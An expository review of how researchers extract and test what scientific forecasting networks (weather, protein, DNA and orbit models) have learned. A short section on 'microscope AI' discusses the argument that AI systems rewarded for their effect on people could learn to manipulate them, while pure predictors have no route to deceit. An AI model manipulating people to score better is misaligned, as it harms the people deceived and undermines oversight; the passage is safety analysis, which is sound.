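# Extracting and checking what scientific prediction models have learned

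## Scientific forecasters and why their knowledge is hard to get at

A scientific forecaster is a neural network trained to predict scientific data, such as the winds six hours from now, a missing piece of a protein or the next letter in a strand of DNA. Its inputs and outputs are measurements rather than language. Between input and output, the network computes a long series of intermediate numbers called activations. Training adjusts the parameters that govern this computation until the predictions come close to the recorded data.

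Some forecasters are already in routine use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model since February 2025 (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, 2026). The physics-based model uses equations that people wrote and can read, but AIFS uses parameters set by training, and researchers know little about what they encode. Extraction means trying to restate something a forecaster has learned in a form that people can read and can test without the forecaster.

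### Three examples and their training

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a weather model from Google DeepMind with 36.7 million parameters. The model predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from the current state and the one six hours earlier. Each state is a grid of 1,038,240 points with 227 values per point, covering five surface variables plus wind, temperature, humidity and other quantities at 37 pressure levels. The model can forecast up to ten days ahead by using its own output as the next input. Its training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, or reanalysis, that ECMWF makes by combining old observations with a physics-based forecasting model. ERA5 has a value at every grid point, including places where nobody measured anything.

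Training minimises squared error. For every variable at every grid point, the software subtracts the ERA5 value from the predicted one and squares the difference. It weights the result by the area of the grid cell, by a fixed importance for the variable and its level, and by a factor that puts fast-changing and slow-changing variables on the same scale. It then averages over up to twelve successive forecast steps, or three days, and adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the average. Because squaring gives large misses extra weight, when a storm's position is uncertain, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a blurred average of the possibilities. Lam and colleagues found that training over more steps made the longer-range forecasts blurrier.

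A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, of twenty common kinds, which biologists write as a string of letters. Protein language models work on these strings. During training, the software hides some of the residues, and the network assigns a probability to each of the twenty possibilities at every hidden place. Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct residue. The loss is about 3.0 for a blind guess of one in twenty, 0.7 for a probability of one half, and almost zero for near-certainty in the right answer. The network can lower its loss by using anything that makes some residues likely given the others, which may be the protein's folded shape, its function, or just its resemblance to relatives in the database.

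Pleiades, from the company Prima Mente, models human DNA together with its methylation, the chemical tags that help regulate genes without altering the DNA sequence. The preprint *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* introduced the model in three sizes, from 90 million to 7 billion parameters, with a proprietary training set of 1.9 trillion tokens. Each token is either one nucleotide (a letter of DNA) or the presence of a methyl group, according to *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a report by Goodfire, a company that builds tools for looking inside networks. Some of the sequences come from cell-free DNA, short fragments that circulate in the blood. Pleiades was trained first to predict each token from the ones before it, a task usually scored with the same logarithm as in the protein case, and then to reconstruct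 sequences. The trade publication GEN reports that it reconstructs cell-free fragments with 83% of the nucleotides right and a 91% match to the original methylation. Prima Mente later trained a separate classifier on the model's internal representations to detect Alzheimer's disease, but the model's original training objective did not include diagnoses.

Training adjusts a network's parameters using only a measure of how far its predictions fall from the record, and no step requires an explanation. If one network reaches a given error by using something like fluid dynamics, and another reaches the same error by relying on a quirk of the archived data, training does not favor the first. The quirk is an example of a shortcut, a pattern that predicts well in the available data but is not part of the phenomenon under study.

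### Experiments in place of questions

A user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer. The reply may be wrong, because a language model produces explanations by continuing text, as it does everything else, and the explanation may not describe the computation that led to the answer. But the reply is a claim in words, so people can check it. GraphCast can't be asked for an explanation or give one, because its inputs and outputs are physical quantities such as pressure and wind. Researchers have to infer what it has learned from experiments. They change the input and watch the output, fit a second model to the activations, alter the activations in mid-computation, or search for a short formula that reproduces the predictions.

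The quantity of numbers makes this laborious. Each of GraphCast's 16 processing layers holds 512 numbers at each of 40,962 points on a mesh around the globe, or about 21 million unlabeled numbers per layer for a single six-hour step. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, describe another difficulty, which researchers studying language models don't face. Concepts in language come with descriptions in language, but specialists in fluid flow still disagree about what counts as a coherent "feature" of a flow, so a researcher may find the right direction in the activations and have no agreed name for it.

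### Decodable, used, true of the world

Statements about what a forecaster "knows" often conflate three claims that need different evidence. Sea ice is a convenient example because MacMillan and Ouellette found activity inside GraphCast that rises and falls with its extent, even though sea ice is neither an input nor an output of the model.

That finding bears on whether sea-ice extent is *decodable*, meaning that a second, simple model can read it out of the activations. This is the weakest of the claims, and it is weaker than it sounds because GraphCast's inputs, listed in Lam and colleagues, include the time of year, the latitude and a map of land and sea. Ice spreads and shrinks with the seasons, so some combination of calendar and latitude would follow the ice curve fairly closely without any information about ice. A stricter test would remove the seasonal cycle and check whether the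 activations also separate years with little ice from years with much. MacMillan and Ouellette found daily and yearly cycles in the activations of a copy of GraphCast with random parameters, so even an untrained model can show a seasonal rhythm.

Information is *used* if altering it inside the forecaster changes the predictions accordingly. Suppose a researcher turned down the ice signal in a winter forecast. If the predicted air over the Arctic Ocean grew warmer, as air does over open water, the model would be using the signal. If the forecast did not change, the signal would be a by-product. MacMillan and Ouellette did not run this test for ice, and they say they show only correlation. They did run it for a signal that follows tropical cyclones, and moderately strengthening or weakening that signal made the forecast storms stronger or weaker.

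Experiments on the network alone cannot settle whether a relation is *true of the world*, because a forecaster can rely heavily on a relation that holds only in its training archive. GraphCast's training archive, ERA5, is partly the product of another forecasting model, so a regularity that GraphCast has learned near the ice edge might reflect how that other model treats ice rather than how ice behaves. Checking this requires other evidence, such as satellite records or field measurements.

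Goodfire draws the same distinctions for Pleiades. It first trained probes, simple models that predict a known quantity from activations, and notes that these show which biological signals are accessible but not which ones the model relies on to predict disease. It adds that even a signal the model does rely on may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the biology of the disease. Goodfire calls this the "interpretability-to-biology gap".

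### The basic measures

R-squared is the share of the variation in a quantity that a prediction accounts for. It equals one minus the ratio of the sum of squared prediction errors to the sum of squared deviations from the average, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. Most of the variation in sea ice within a year is seasonal, so a prediction based only on the date would have a high R-squared, and a model's R-squared means little unless that baseline is reported too.

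F1 suits yes-or-no questions in which "yes" is rare. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that raise an alarm). For cyclones, Liu and colleagues compute it as twice the overlap between the area a signal marks and the area the storm covers, divided by the sum of the two areas. If the storm covers 100 mesh points, the signal marks 150 and 75 overlap, F1 is 2 × 75 / (100 + 150), or 0.6. Plain accuracy would be useless here because cyclones are so rare. In MacMillan and Ouellette's data, points without a cyclone outnumber points with one by roughly 10,000 to one, so a detector that never reports a cyclone is right 99.99% of the time but has an F1 of zero.

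AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen positive case (such as a patient) above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

A confidence interval shows how much a figure might vary from sample to sample. A method that produces 95% intervals will include the true value in 95% of cases over many repetitions. When Goodfire tested a simple Alzheimer's classifier on 25 people from a separate cohort, the AUROC was 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.56 (slightly better than chance) to 0.95 (nearly perfect).

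These figures are meaningful only when measured on held-out data, examples that played no part in training or in choices about the model's design. Lam and colleagues trained on the years 1979–2015, used 2016 and 2017 to choose between designs, and did not look at 2018–2021 until they had fixed everything. They split the data by date because one day's weather resembles the next day's. If they had drawn test days at random from the training years, the training data would have included almost the same weather. On held-out weather, GraphCast beat HRES, ECMWF's leading physics-based forecast, on 90.3% of 1,380 comparisons. A result like that rules out mere memorising, but the model could still be relying on a shortcut, because held-out data from the same archive share the archive's quirks.

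### The scientific motive

A forecasting network may have found something in its data that nobody has noticed, which is a reason to study it even if its forecasts are already useful. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research into the inner workings of networks, argues that older tools for finding patterns carry human assumptions, typically that variables relate linearly, and cannot handle very large collections of mixed data. Networks can handle such data, but for a long time this had little scientific value because nobody could interpret what they had found. The survey's examples of how this is changing include a network trained on defendants' mugshots and judges' decisions, which researchers examined to learn how faces affect judgments, and another that pointed to previously unknown features of cell shape that predict protein expression in immune cells.

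MacMillan and Ouellette have a similar hope for physics. They suggest that researchers may not need to continue relying on small, readable models for insight and large, opaque ones for usable forecasts. Goodfire goes further and writes that genomic models such as Arc Institute's Evo 2 have developed conceptual frameworks that "may transcend current human understanding", though this is a company's expectation about its own line of work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges a practical limit, which is that the work takes expertise in machine learning, interpretability and the science concerned, and few fields have people with all three.

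### Microscope AI

The survey calls this kind of work "microscope AI", an older term from AI safety. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described the views of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Olah commented that the account was pretty accurate and credited the term to Nick Cammarata.

Olah thought the safety community had accepted too readily that somebody must build agents, AI systems that take actions in the world. People could instead train a predictive model on a large body of data, inspect it to find out what it had learned, and act on that knowledge themselves. Hubinger reports a comparison with Google Translate, where an ordinary user wants a translation but the microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge the system implicitly contains.

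The argument for safety is based on what training rewards. A system scored on its effect on people can score better by manipulating them, whereas a forecaster is scored against a record that already exists. GraphCast's output cannot alter the weather of 1997 in ERA5, so anticipating a reader's reaction never lowers the error. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Steven Byrnes argued that the safety feature that matters is that the system does not model the downstream consequences of its outputs, and so has no route to deceit. He left open whether training by prediction alone would stay safe for a far more capable system. Olah held that systems trained by reinforcement, which rewards them for the results of their actions, present a much wider range of accident risks than predictors do.

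The argument is easy to accept for a weather model, but it matters little there because hardly anyone worries that a weather model will deceive them. It would matter a great deal if predictors could replace agents, but Olah was pessimistic about that. He agreed that microscopes would probably lose out to agents in competition, and he placed most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability, such as auditing systems before release. Hubinger answered that a group of developers with a strong lead might be able to keep using microscopes for some time. The scientific use does not face this problem, since ECMWF runs its forecaster anyway and studying the network does not make its forecasts less accurate.

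A more serious objection, which applies to both motives, is that a network good enough to be worth reading may be too hard for people to understand. Olah partly concedes this in the account given in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. He thought that very simple models are readable, that somewhat larger ones are muddled because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and that stronger ones become clearer again. His evidence was that InceptionV1, a network for classifying images, is easier to interpret than the earlier and weaker AlexNet. Past roughly human-level performance, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become more alien. It is hard to say where a forecaster belongs on this curve. People can recognise a dog, so they can judge whether a network's concept of a dog resembles theirs, but nobody reads raw methylation patterns by eye, so "human level" has no clear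 meaning for that task.

Daniel Filan pressed the objection in a later review of the post. Programs stronger than AlphaGo had been freely available for a couple of years, and go players had learned a lot from the programs' moves and estimated chances of winning. But to his knowledge, nobody had learned anything new about go from the programs' internals. He also pointed out that a network may use simple concepts that investigators still cannot recover from the level they can inspect. Neuroscientists have this problem with human concepts, which people understand easily but which are very hard to find in the brain's wiring.

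Olah had been more hopeful in 2019, when a commenter asked where the go program AlphaGo Zero belonged on his curve. He called any answer speculation, but hoped that people could understand the program's abstractions with effort, and expected the effort to grow as abstractions became more alien. Researchers have since done in chess what Filan found lacking in go. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work from 2023 that extracted novel concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to top grandmasters. Hubinger had given a different answer in the post itself. He suspected that readability falls at the far end of the curve only because the reader is an unaided human, and that an "amplified overseer", a person working with AI assistance, might keep up. Researchers have begun to build something similar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety,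 describes language models that choose and run probes and other tools on a second network without supervision. But it also reports that current tools for reading internals, including models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have not clearly helped these agents, so Hubinger's idea remains unproven.

Learning from a forecaster doesn't require understanding the whole network. Researchers who treat models as microscopes have recently looked mostly for particular things. AMIR Lab, a group at Georgia Tech, describes protein models as digital microscopes in a 2026 article and traces the computations inside them to locate functional sites and structural motifs. Goodfire likewise took one interpretable quantity, the length of DNA fragments, from Pleiades, a network with seven billion parameters. Anyone with blood samples can test it with an ordinary logistic regression.

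## Experiments in simulated worlds whose laws are known

In a simulated world, researchers choose the laws, generate data from them, train a network on the data alone and then look for the laws in the network. Failures are easy to recognise because the researchers can compare what they find with a complete list of the laws. No such list exists for the atmosphere, so they can't check a weather model this way, but simulated worlds are tiny compared with the atmosphere.

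### Equal accuracy from different models

Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which is enough to work out where the planet will be next month. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The two accounts predict the same positions for a single planet, so we cannot use a record of past positions to choose between them. They differ on things the record does not include, such as how hard the sun pulls or how the planet would move if a second star passed by.

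Many different models can reach about the same accuracy on the same task, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Underspecification means that the data and the training objective don't determine which of these models training will produce. Networks that score alike on familiar data may then behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs, and a network that fits the data more closely may still do worse on those inputs. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), a study of networks that predict video, two networks trained from scratch fitted the data more closely than networks built on large pretrained video models, but failed on new poses and scenes that the pretrained ones could handle.

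When data are limited, what a learner does on new inputs depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some functions rather than others. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that, averaged over all the functions that could have produced the data, no learning algorithm does better than another on inputs it has not seen. An algorithm that works well in practice must therefore be biased toward the kinds of functions that occur in practice. A trained network's bias comes partly from its design and partly from what it has learned so far.

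Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use this leaning as evidence. They start from a candidate world model, a set of underlying states and rules from which the observed data follow. A network that has learned those states should rely on them when it learns something new from a few examples, as a physicist relies on mass and distance to solve a new problem about orbits.

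### The inductive bias probe

The simplest version of the test applies to worlds with a finite number of states. In a board game, the state is the arrangement of the pieces, and many sequences of moves lead to the same arrangement. Vafa and colleagues create 100 datasets of 100 examples each. For each dataset, they flip a coin to assign each state a label, 0 or 1, and give that label to all inputs that lead to the state. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained network on each dataset, briefly continuing its training on the new task. All 100 networks then label the same held-out inputs.

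Accuracy would be a poor score here, because the coin flips make the labels of unseen states arbitrary. The probe instead compares predictions for pairs of inputs:

- R-IB, the inductive bias toward respecting state, is the share of pairs in the *same* state that receive the same prediction.
- D-IB, the inductive bias toward distinguishing state, is one minus the share of pairs in *different* states that receive the same prediction.

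Both are averages over all the fine-tuned networks. As an example, suppose that inputs a and b lead to one state, c and d lead to another, and three rounds of fine-tuning produce these predictions:

| Fit | a | b | c | d | Same-state pairs that agree | Different-state pairs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 4 |

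R-IB is 5/6, because five of the six same-state comparisons agree. D-IB is 1 − 6/12, or 1/2. The second fit splits a state in two, which lowers R-IB. The third merges the states, which lowers D-IB but does not change R-IB. A network that gave every input the same answer would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0, so neither score means much without the other.

The published scores are on a different scale. With coin-flip labels, two different states share a label half the time, so even a perfect learner has a D-IB of about 1/2 under the formula. Yet the results table has values as high as 0.990. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores but describe the new scale inconsistently. Their appendix says that 0 corresponds to perfect accuracy and 1 to random guessing, but also that large values indicate a stronger bias toward the state. In the table's caption, 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of an uninformative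 model. The caption is almost certainly right, because the table's column headings also mark higher scores as better. The scores given below follow the caption's scale. The paper gives no formula for the rescaling, so readers cannot convert a published score back into shares like the 5/6 above.

### Othello and a walk along a line

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to two small worlds. In one, a walker moves along a row of two to five squares, and the network receives only the list of moves (left, right or stay). The other is the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing pieces on an eight-by-eight board. The network receives the list of squares played in each of 20 million games. The researchers trained five network designs to predict the next move. For all five, the top prediction was a legal move every time on the five-square row and at least 99.2% of the time in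 Othello.

The probe scores were much less impressive. On the row, they were high with few squares and fell as the row grew longer. With five squares, an LSTM (a network that carries a running memory along the sequence) scored 0.782 for R-IB and 0.921 for D-IB. A transformer (the design behind most language models, which can consult all earlier entries at once) scored 0.483 and 0.677. In Othello, the transformer scored 0.703 and 0.624. An identical transformer with no pretraining scored 0.708 and 0.843, so pretraining on millions of games raised neither score.

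Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same next moves, and a network that has to predict only the next move doesn't need to distinguish them at that point. To test this, they fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions were often wrong, but even the wrong ones frequently had the same legal moves as the true board. They also split D-IB by whether two different boards allow the same moves. For the Othello transformer, it was 0.458 when the legal moves were the same and 0.625 when they differed, and the gap had the same direction in all five designs. The networks seem to keep enough of the board to determine the legal moves, but not to keep much of the rest reliably.

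The networks may still have learned other things about the board. The researchers also fine-tuned them to answer which color has more pieces, whether black has more in the top or the bottom half, and whether black has more along the edges. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% on the first question, from 85.5% to 96.5% on the second and from 96.7% to 99.6% on the third. A rough picture of the board helps a lot in counting pieces, whereas learning arbitrary labels requires telling individual boards apart. A network with a low probe score can therefore still have much useful, approximate knowledge of the board.

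Vafa and colleagues write that networks with better probe scores also transfer better to these tasks, citing correlations between accuracy and the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). However, they print the correlations without their signs. Recomputing them from the published tables, over all ten pretrained and untrained networks, gives about −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96, so a higher ratio went with worse transfer. Much of this negative correlation comes from one untrained recurrent network, which was at or near the bottom on every task. Its predictions differed widely even within a state (R-IB 0.228, D-IB 0.990), giving it a ratio of about 23, far higher than any other network's. The claim that the probe predicts usefulness on new tasks is therefore much weaker than the paper suggests, but the evidence that the networks group boards by legal moves does not depend on that claim.

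The scores also vary with the fine-tuning. When the researchers gave the Othello transformer 500 examples per dataset instead of 10, D-IB rose from 0.363 to 0.853 and R-IB fell from 0.862 to 0.578. Comparisons between networks are fair only when the networks are fine-tuned in the same way, and no single score describes a network in general.

Other researchers have reached a more favorable view of Othello networks. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained a network on game records and found that they could decode the board from its activations, which they took as evidence of a world model. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of language model, including GPT-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and describes its results as more direct evidence for the same conclusion. These findings do not necessarily contradict the inductive bias probe results, because the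 probe measures only whether a network relies on the board when learning a new task, and a board can be decodable from the activations even if the network does not use it that way.

### Accurate orbits and five wrong laws

For planetary motion, Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, leaving out the tiny pulls between planets. They recorded only positions, either weekly or every six months. They rounded each coordinate into one of 7,000 bins covering 100 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each bin was about 0.014 AU wide. They then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 20 billion tokens to predict the next position.

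The model's forecasts were excellent, with an R-squared above 0.9999 on solar systems held out from training. A high R-squared is easy to reach because the planets move slowly, but repeating the last known position gave a squared error about 6,000 times the model's one step ahead and about 1,000 times the model's after 100 steps.

To test whether the transformer relied on Newton's quantities, the researchers used a version of the probe for continuous states. The state now consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and each of the 100 small datasets contains values of a different simple function of it. The researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state. The fine-tuned transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

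In a more concrete test, the researchers fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on the eight planets of our solar system. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that reproduced its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of test points, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five formulas did not contain the distance. The same search found the true law all five times when applied to the oracle's predictions.

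The experiment shows that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but it does not establish Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five formulas describe one fine-tuned network, and the search could combine only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses. If the network's errors follow no short formula, the search will still return whichever combination fits the sample best, and that combination will change from sample to sample.

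The comparison with the oracle is also uneven. The oracle receives the planet's mass, but the transformer receives only positions, and the path of a light planet around a heavy star hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Even with perfect knowledge of Newton's laws, no one could calculate the strength of the force from such a path. The researchers partly compensate by adding two known forces from each test system to the training data, and two of their other results avoid the problem. In the solar-system test, they scaled the forces separately for each planet, so the planet's mass did not matter, and the predictions were still poor. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies of similar mass, which visibly move each other. The formula from that network was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is still wrong, although it does weaken with distance.

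### The reply: transformers like Kepler and like Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the failure to the set-up rather than to prediction itself. They argue that three changes are enough to make a transformer learn a Newtonian model, even though none of them supplies the law of gravity.

The first change concerns the bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers. These lists are random at the start of training, so the lists for two neighboring bins are no more alike than those for two bins at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from data which bins are close together. Liu and colleagues tried to read each bin's coordinate from its list with a linear probe, using the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. The probe recovered the general layout of space, with an R-squared of about 0.86, but a circular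 orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds.

In a simpler world of sine waves they measured how this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D. Its error followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Under this formula, keeping the map equally good with twice as many bins requires about 2.2 times as much data. The formula comes from runs with at most 1,024 bins, and extra data helped less in larger runs.

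Liu and colleagues go too far when they call the poor map a "deal breaker" because a network that cannot recover distances cannot calculate gravity. The same network predicted positions with an R-squared above 0.9999, so precise spatial information must be available somewhere in its computation, even if a linear probe cannot read it from the first layer. Liu and colleagues concede that the map might be stored in a nonlinear form. The bins may well make a simple law harder to learn, but the probe result does not show that they make it impossible.

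Using continuous coordinates removes the need to learn a map, but it also removes the restriction to permitted values that could correct small errors. These errors accumulate when a network feeds its own predictions back as inputs. In the experiments, the simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues' second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With moderate noise, continuous coordinates gave better forecasts than bins at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had found bins better.

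The third change, to the length of the context, produced the result in the paper's title. Context is the stretch of past positions that the network can use. Newton's law determines acceleration, and for a short time step Δt this gives approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

Two past positions are therefore enough if the network can work out the acceleration. With 100 positions, it could instead fit an ellipse to the points and continue along it.

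Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths and used linear probes to look for the force and the parameters of the ellipse. These parameters were the lengths of its two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis and grows as the ellipse becomes more elongated. With a context of 100, the probes recovered the ellipse parameters with an R-squared of about 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. With a context of 2, the R-squared was about 0.9 for the ellipse parameters and about 0.999 for the force. Intermediate context lengths gave results in between. They call the long-context network Keplerian and the short-context one Newtonian.

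### How far the reply reaches

Probes show that a quantity can be decoded, but not whether the network uses it. Liu and colleagues did not alter the force signal to see whether the predicted orbits would bend accordingly. That test matters more than usual here because the force was so easy to obtain. In their simulations the star never moves and its mass never changes, so the force on the planet is a fixed function of the planet's position, which the network receives as input. If a layer computes many curved functions of position, a linear probe might be able to combine them into the force, whether or not the network needs it. An untrained network of the same design would show how much of the 0.999 is possible without training, but the paper reports no such control. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), which tests what transformers learn about random processes with fully specified rules, includes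 this comparison.

The long-context network also receives the current position, yet the force was harder to read from it. So context length does affect which information is easy to read from a trained network, even if the absolute figures make the Newtonian interpretation look stronger than it is.

The recipe works because the training data has a single fixed mass for the star. Two positions give a planet's velocity, but measuring how strongly a star pulls takes at least three. In the simulations of Vafa and colleagues, the stars range from half to five times the mass of the sun, so a network with a context of 2 could not distinguish a heavy star from a light one. A network that had learned gravity in general would have to infer the mass from the orbit and adjust the force to match, and Liu and colleagues did not test that.

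The two papers also measure different things. Vafa and colleagues studied what the network learned when they trained it further. They did not look for a gravitational force in its internal representations, though Liu and colleagues describe them as having found none there. Liu and colleagues do not report the inductive bias probe for their own networks, so a Newtonian transformer might pass or fail it. Until somebody runs that test, the reply does not really answer the original finding.

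The longer context predicted better, which is the most awkward result for anyone hoping to learn new laws from forecasting models. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the ellipse, which averages over many points and so is less affected by noise. A developer who wanted the best forecasts would choose the Keplerian network, and its error would give no sign that a simpler law lay behind the data. Liu and colleagues chose a context of 2 because they already knew that Newton's law needs two past positions. They acknowledge a similar limit in their probes, which can find only quantities that the researcher has thought to look for. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier success that relied on even more prior knowledge. It recovered the law of gravity from a graph network with Newton's laws of motion built into its design.

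### Later experiments

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, came closest to repeating the original orbit experiment. They kept the 7,000 bins, the long context and a transformer of about the same size, but trained it on only 100,000 systems with one planet each. They then fine-tuned it on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.337. This score may overstate what the model learned, because on one orbit, always predicting the same direction scored slightly better than a related network did.

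Changes to the network also improved the forecasts, with mixed effects on the force. A version that predicts each planet's next step from the distances and relative motions of the bodies cut the average squared error in position from 1.08 to 0.063 square AU, but its force directions scored only 0.246. A version that also learned how its own activations should change from one moment to the next scored higher on force, at 0.544, but forecast less accurately than the distance-based version. These force scores come from a single training run per version, so the exact ranking may not hold. They do suggest that more accurate forecasts don't always come with more accurate forces.

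Christou and colleagues also tried to read acceleration directly from the activations of four such networks, without fine-tuning. The error was between 98.7% and 99.4% of the error from always predicting zero. Liu and colleagues reported near-perfect figures, but the difference is hard to interpret because the bins, the varying masses and the long context could each contribute to it. Christou and colleagues did not try continuous coordinates with a short context, so it appears to be an open question whether another group would obtain the Newtonian result.

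One of their tests, which needs no probe, adds a second planet that exerts no pull on the first and so leaves the first planet's true orbit unchanged. A network that predicts positions relative to the star had a squared error of 0.66 square AU without the second planet and 5.04 with it, about the same as repeating the last known position would give. The network had trained only on single planets, so a two-planet system was out of distribution. Newton's laws give the same orbit in both cases, so whatever the network had learned instead worked only for the kind of system it had seen.

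Experiments on other simulated worlds show how to test whether a network uses the information that can be decoded from its activations. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes a method for networks that receive a physical parameter together with a history of states. The method runs the network twice with the same history but different parameters, copies part of the activations from one run into the other, and measures how far the prediction moves. A score of 1 means that it moves all the way to the prediction of the run the activations came from, and 0 means that it gets no closer. The same procedure, applied to orbits around stars of different masses, could show whether a network's signal for the star's pull affects its prediction of the planet's motion.

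*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a completed test of this kind, using transformers trained on sequences produced by interacting agents. Each agent's belief state could be read out of the activations, but the paper describes this finding as only correlational. The next experiment replaced one agent's belief in the network with a different belief and compared the network's next prediction with the mathematically correct one for the altered belief. The prediction was almost as accurate as the unaltered network's predictions for the original sequence, which is evidence that the network uses the beliefs it encodes.

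## Physical experiments carried out on weather forecasters

Meteorologists have no complete list of the atmosphere's laws, but they know how it should respond to certain disturbances. Researchers can therefore experiment on a learned weather model by starting it from an artificial state, running it forward and comparing the response with theory. This requires no access to the model's activations. It is also much easier than doing the same experiment on a physics-based model, which is hard to start from such a state.

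### Four disturbances with known outcomes

*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) describes four such experiments on Pangu-Weather, Huawei's weather model. Its developers trained four networks on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017, one for each time step of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours.

Each experiment started from a seasonal average, such as the mean of all December–February weather, which is smoother than any real day. Left alone, the network would change this average from one step to the next. Hakim and Masanam measured the change it made in a single step and subtracted it every time:

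next state = N(current state) − [N(average) − average] + forcing

Here N is the network's forecast and the forcing is any steady push the experimenter adds. Without a disturbance the average now stays still, so any movement must be a response to what the experimenter added. In all four experiments, the effects spread outward gradually. Waves in a real fluid also carry a local disturbance outward at a limited speed, but nothing in Pangu's training imposes such a limit, and Hakim and Masanam had expected local disturbances to affect the whole globe immediately.

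The first disturbance warmed the tropical air around 120°E by 0.1 °C per day. According to a classical theory by Matsuno and Gill, low-level winds along the equator should converge on the heated region, and low-pressure swirls should form at its western end, one on each side of the equator. The heating should also send chains of alternating highs and lows toward the poles, with the stronger chain in the winter hemisphere. Pangu produced all of these features. By day 20, the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of the flow in the middle of the atmosphere, in some places differed from its average by more than 100 metres.

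In the second experiment, Hakim and Masanam placed a trough, a dip in the 500 hPa surface, at the western end of the North Pacific storm track in winter. Such a trough normally sets off a surface cyclone to its east. The trough and cyclone line up vertically as the storm matures, and new disturbances form downstream, spreading faster than the trough itself moves. Pangu reproduced this sequence within four days. It also produced smaller, warm-centred storms behind the main one, like the polar lows of the winter Pacific. When the experiment started from the summer average, the cyclones were much weaker and there were no polar lows.

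The third experiment tested geostrophic adjustment. Air accelerates toward low pressure, but in the Northern Hemisphere the Earth's rotation turns it to the right until it flows around the low. Hakim and Masanam lowered the 500 hPa surface by 100 metres in one region and left the winds, temperature and all other levels unchanged. After one hour, air was moving toward the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it had reached 10 metres per second and turned clockwise. After six hours, it was flowing almost parallel to the height contours, and the low had weakened to 58 metres below average. This timing is about right, since a Foucault pendulum at that latitude takes roughly nine hours to make a quarter turn. On the equator, where the turning effect vanishes, Pangu's winds turned more slowly.

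The last disturbance was a weak low over the tropical Atlantic, the kind from which hurricanes usually develop. Such a low needs a certain minimum strength to develop, as well as moist air, because condensing water vapour releases the heat that drives the storm. In Pangu, lows shallower than about 5 hPa did not intensify, and deeper ones intensified rapidly. Stronger storms also took a more northerly track, as theory predicts. When Hakim and Masanam set the humidity to zero for one of the lows that had intensified rapidly, it decayed.

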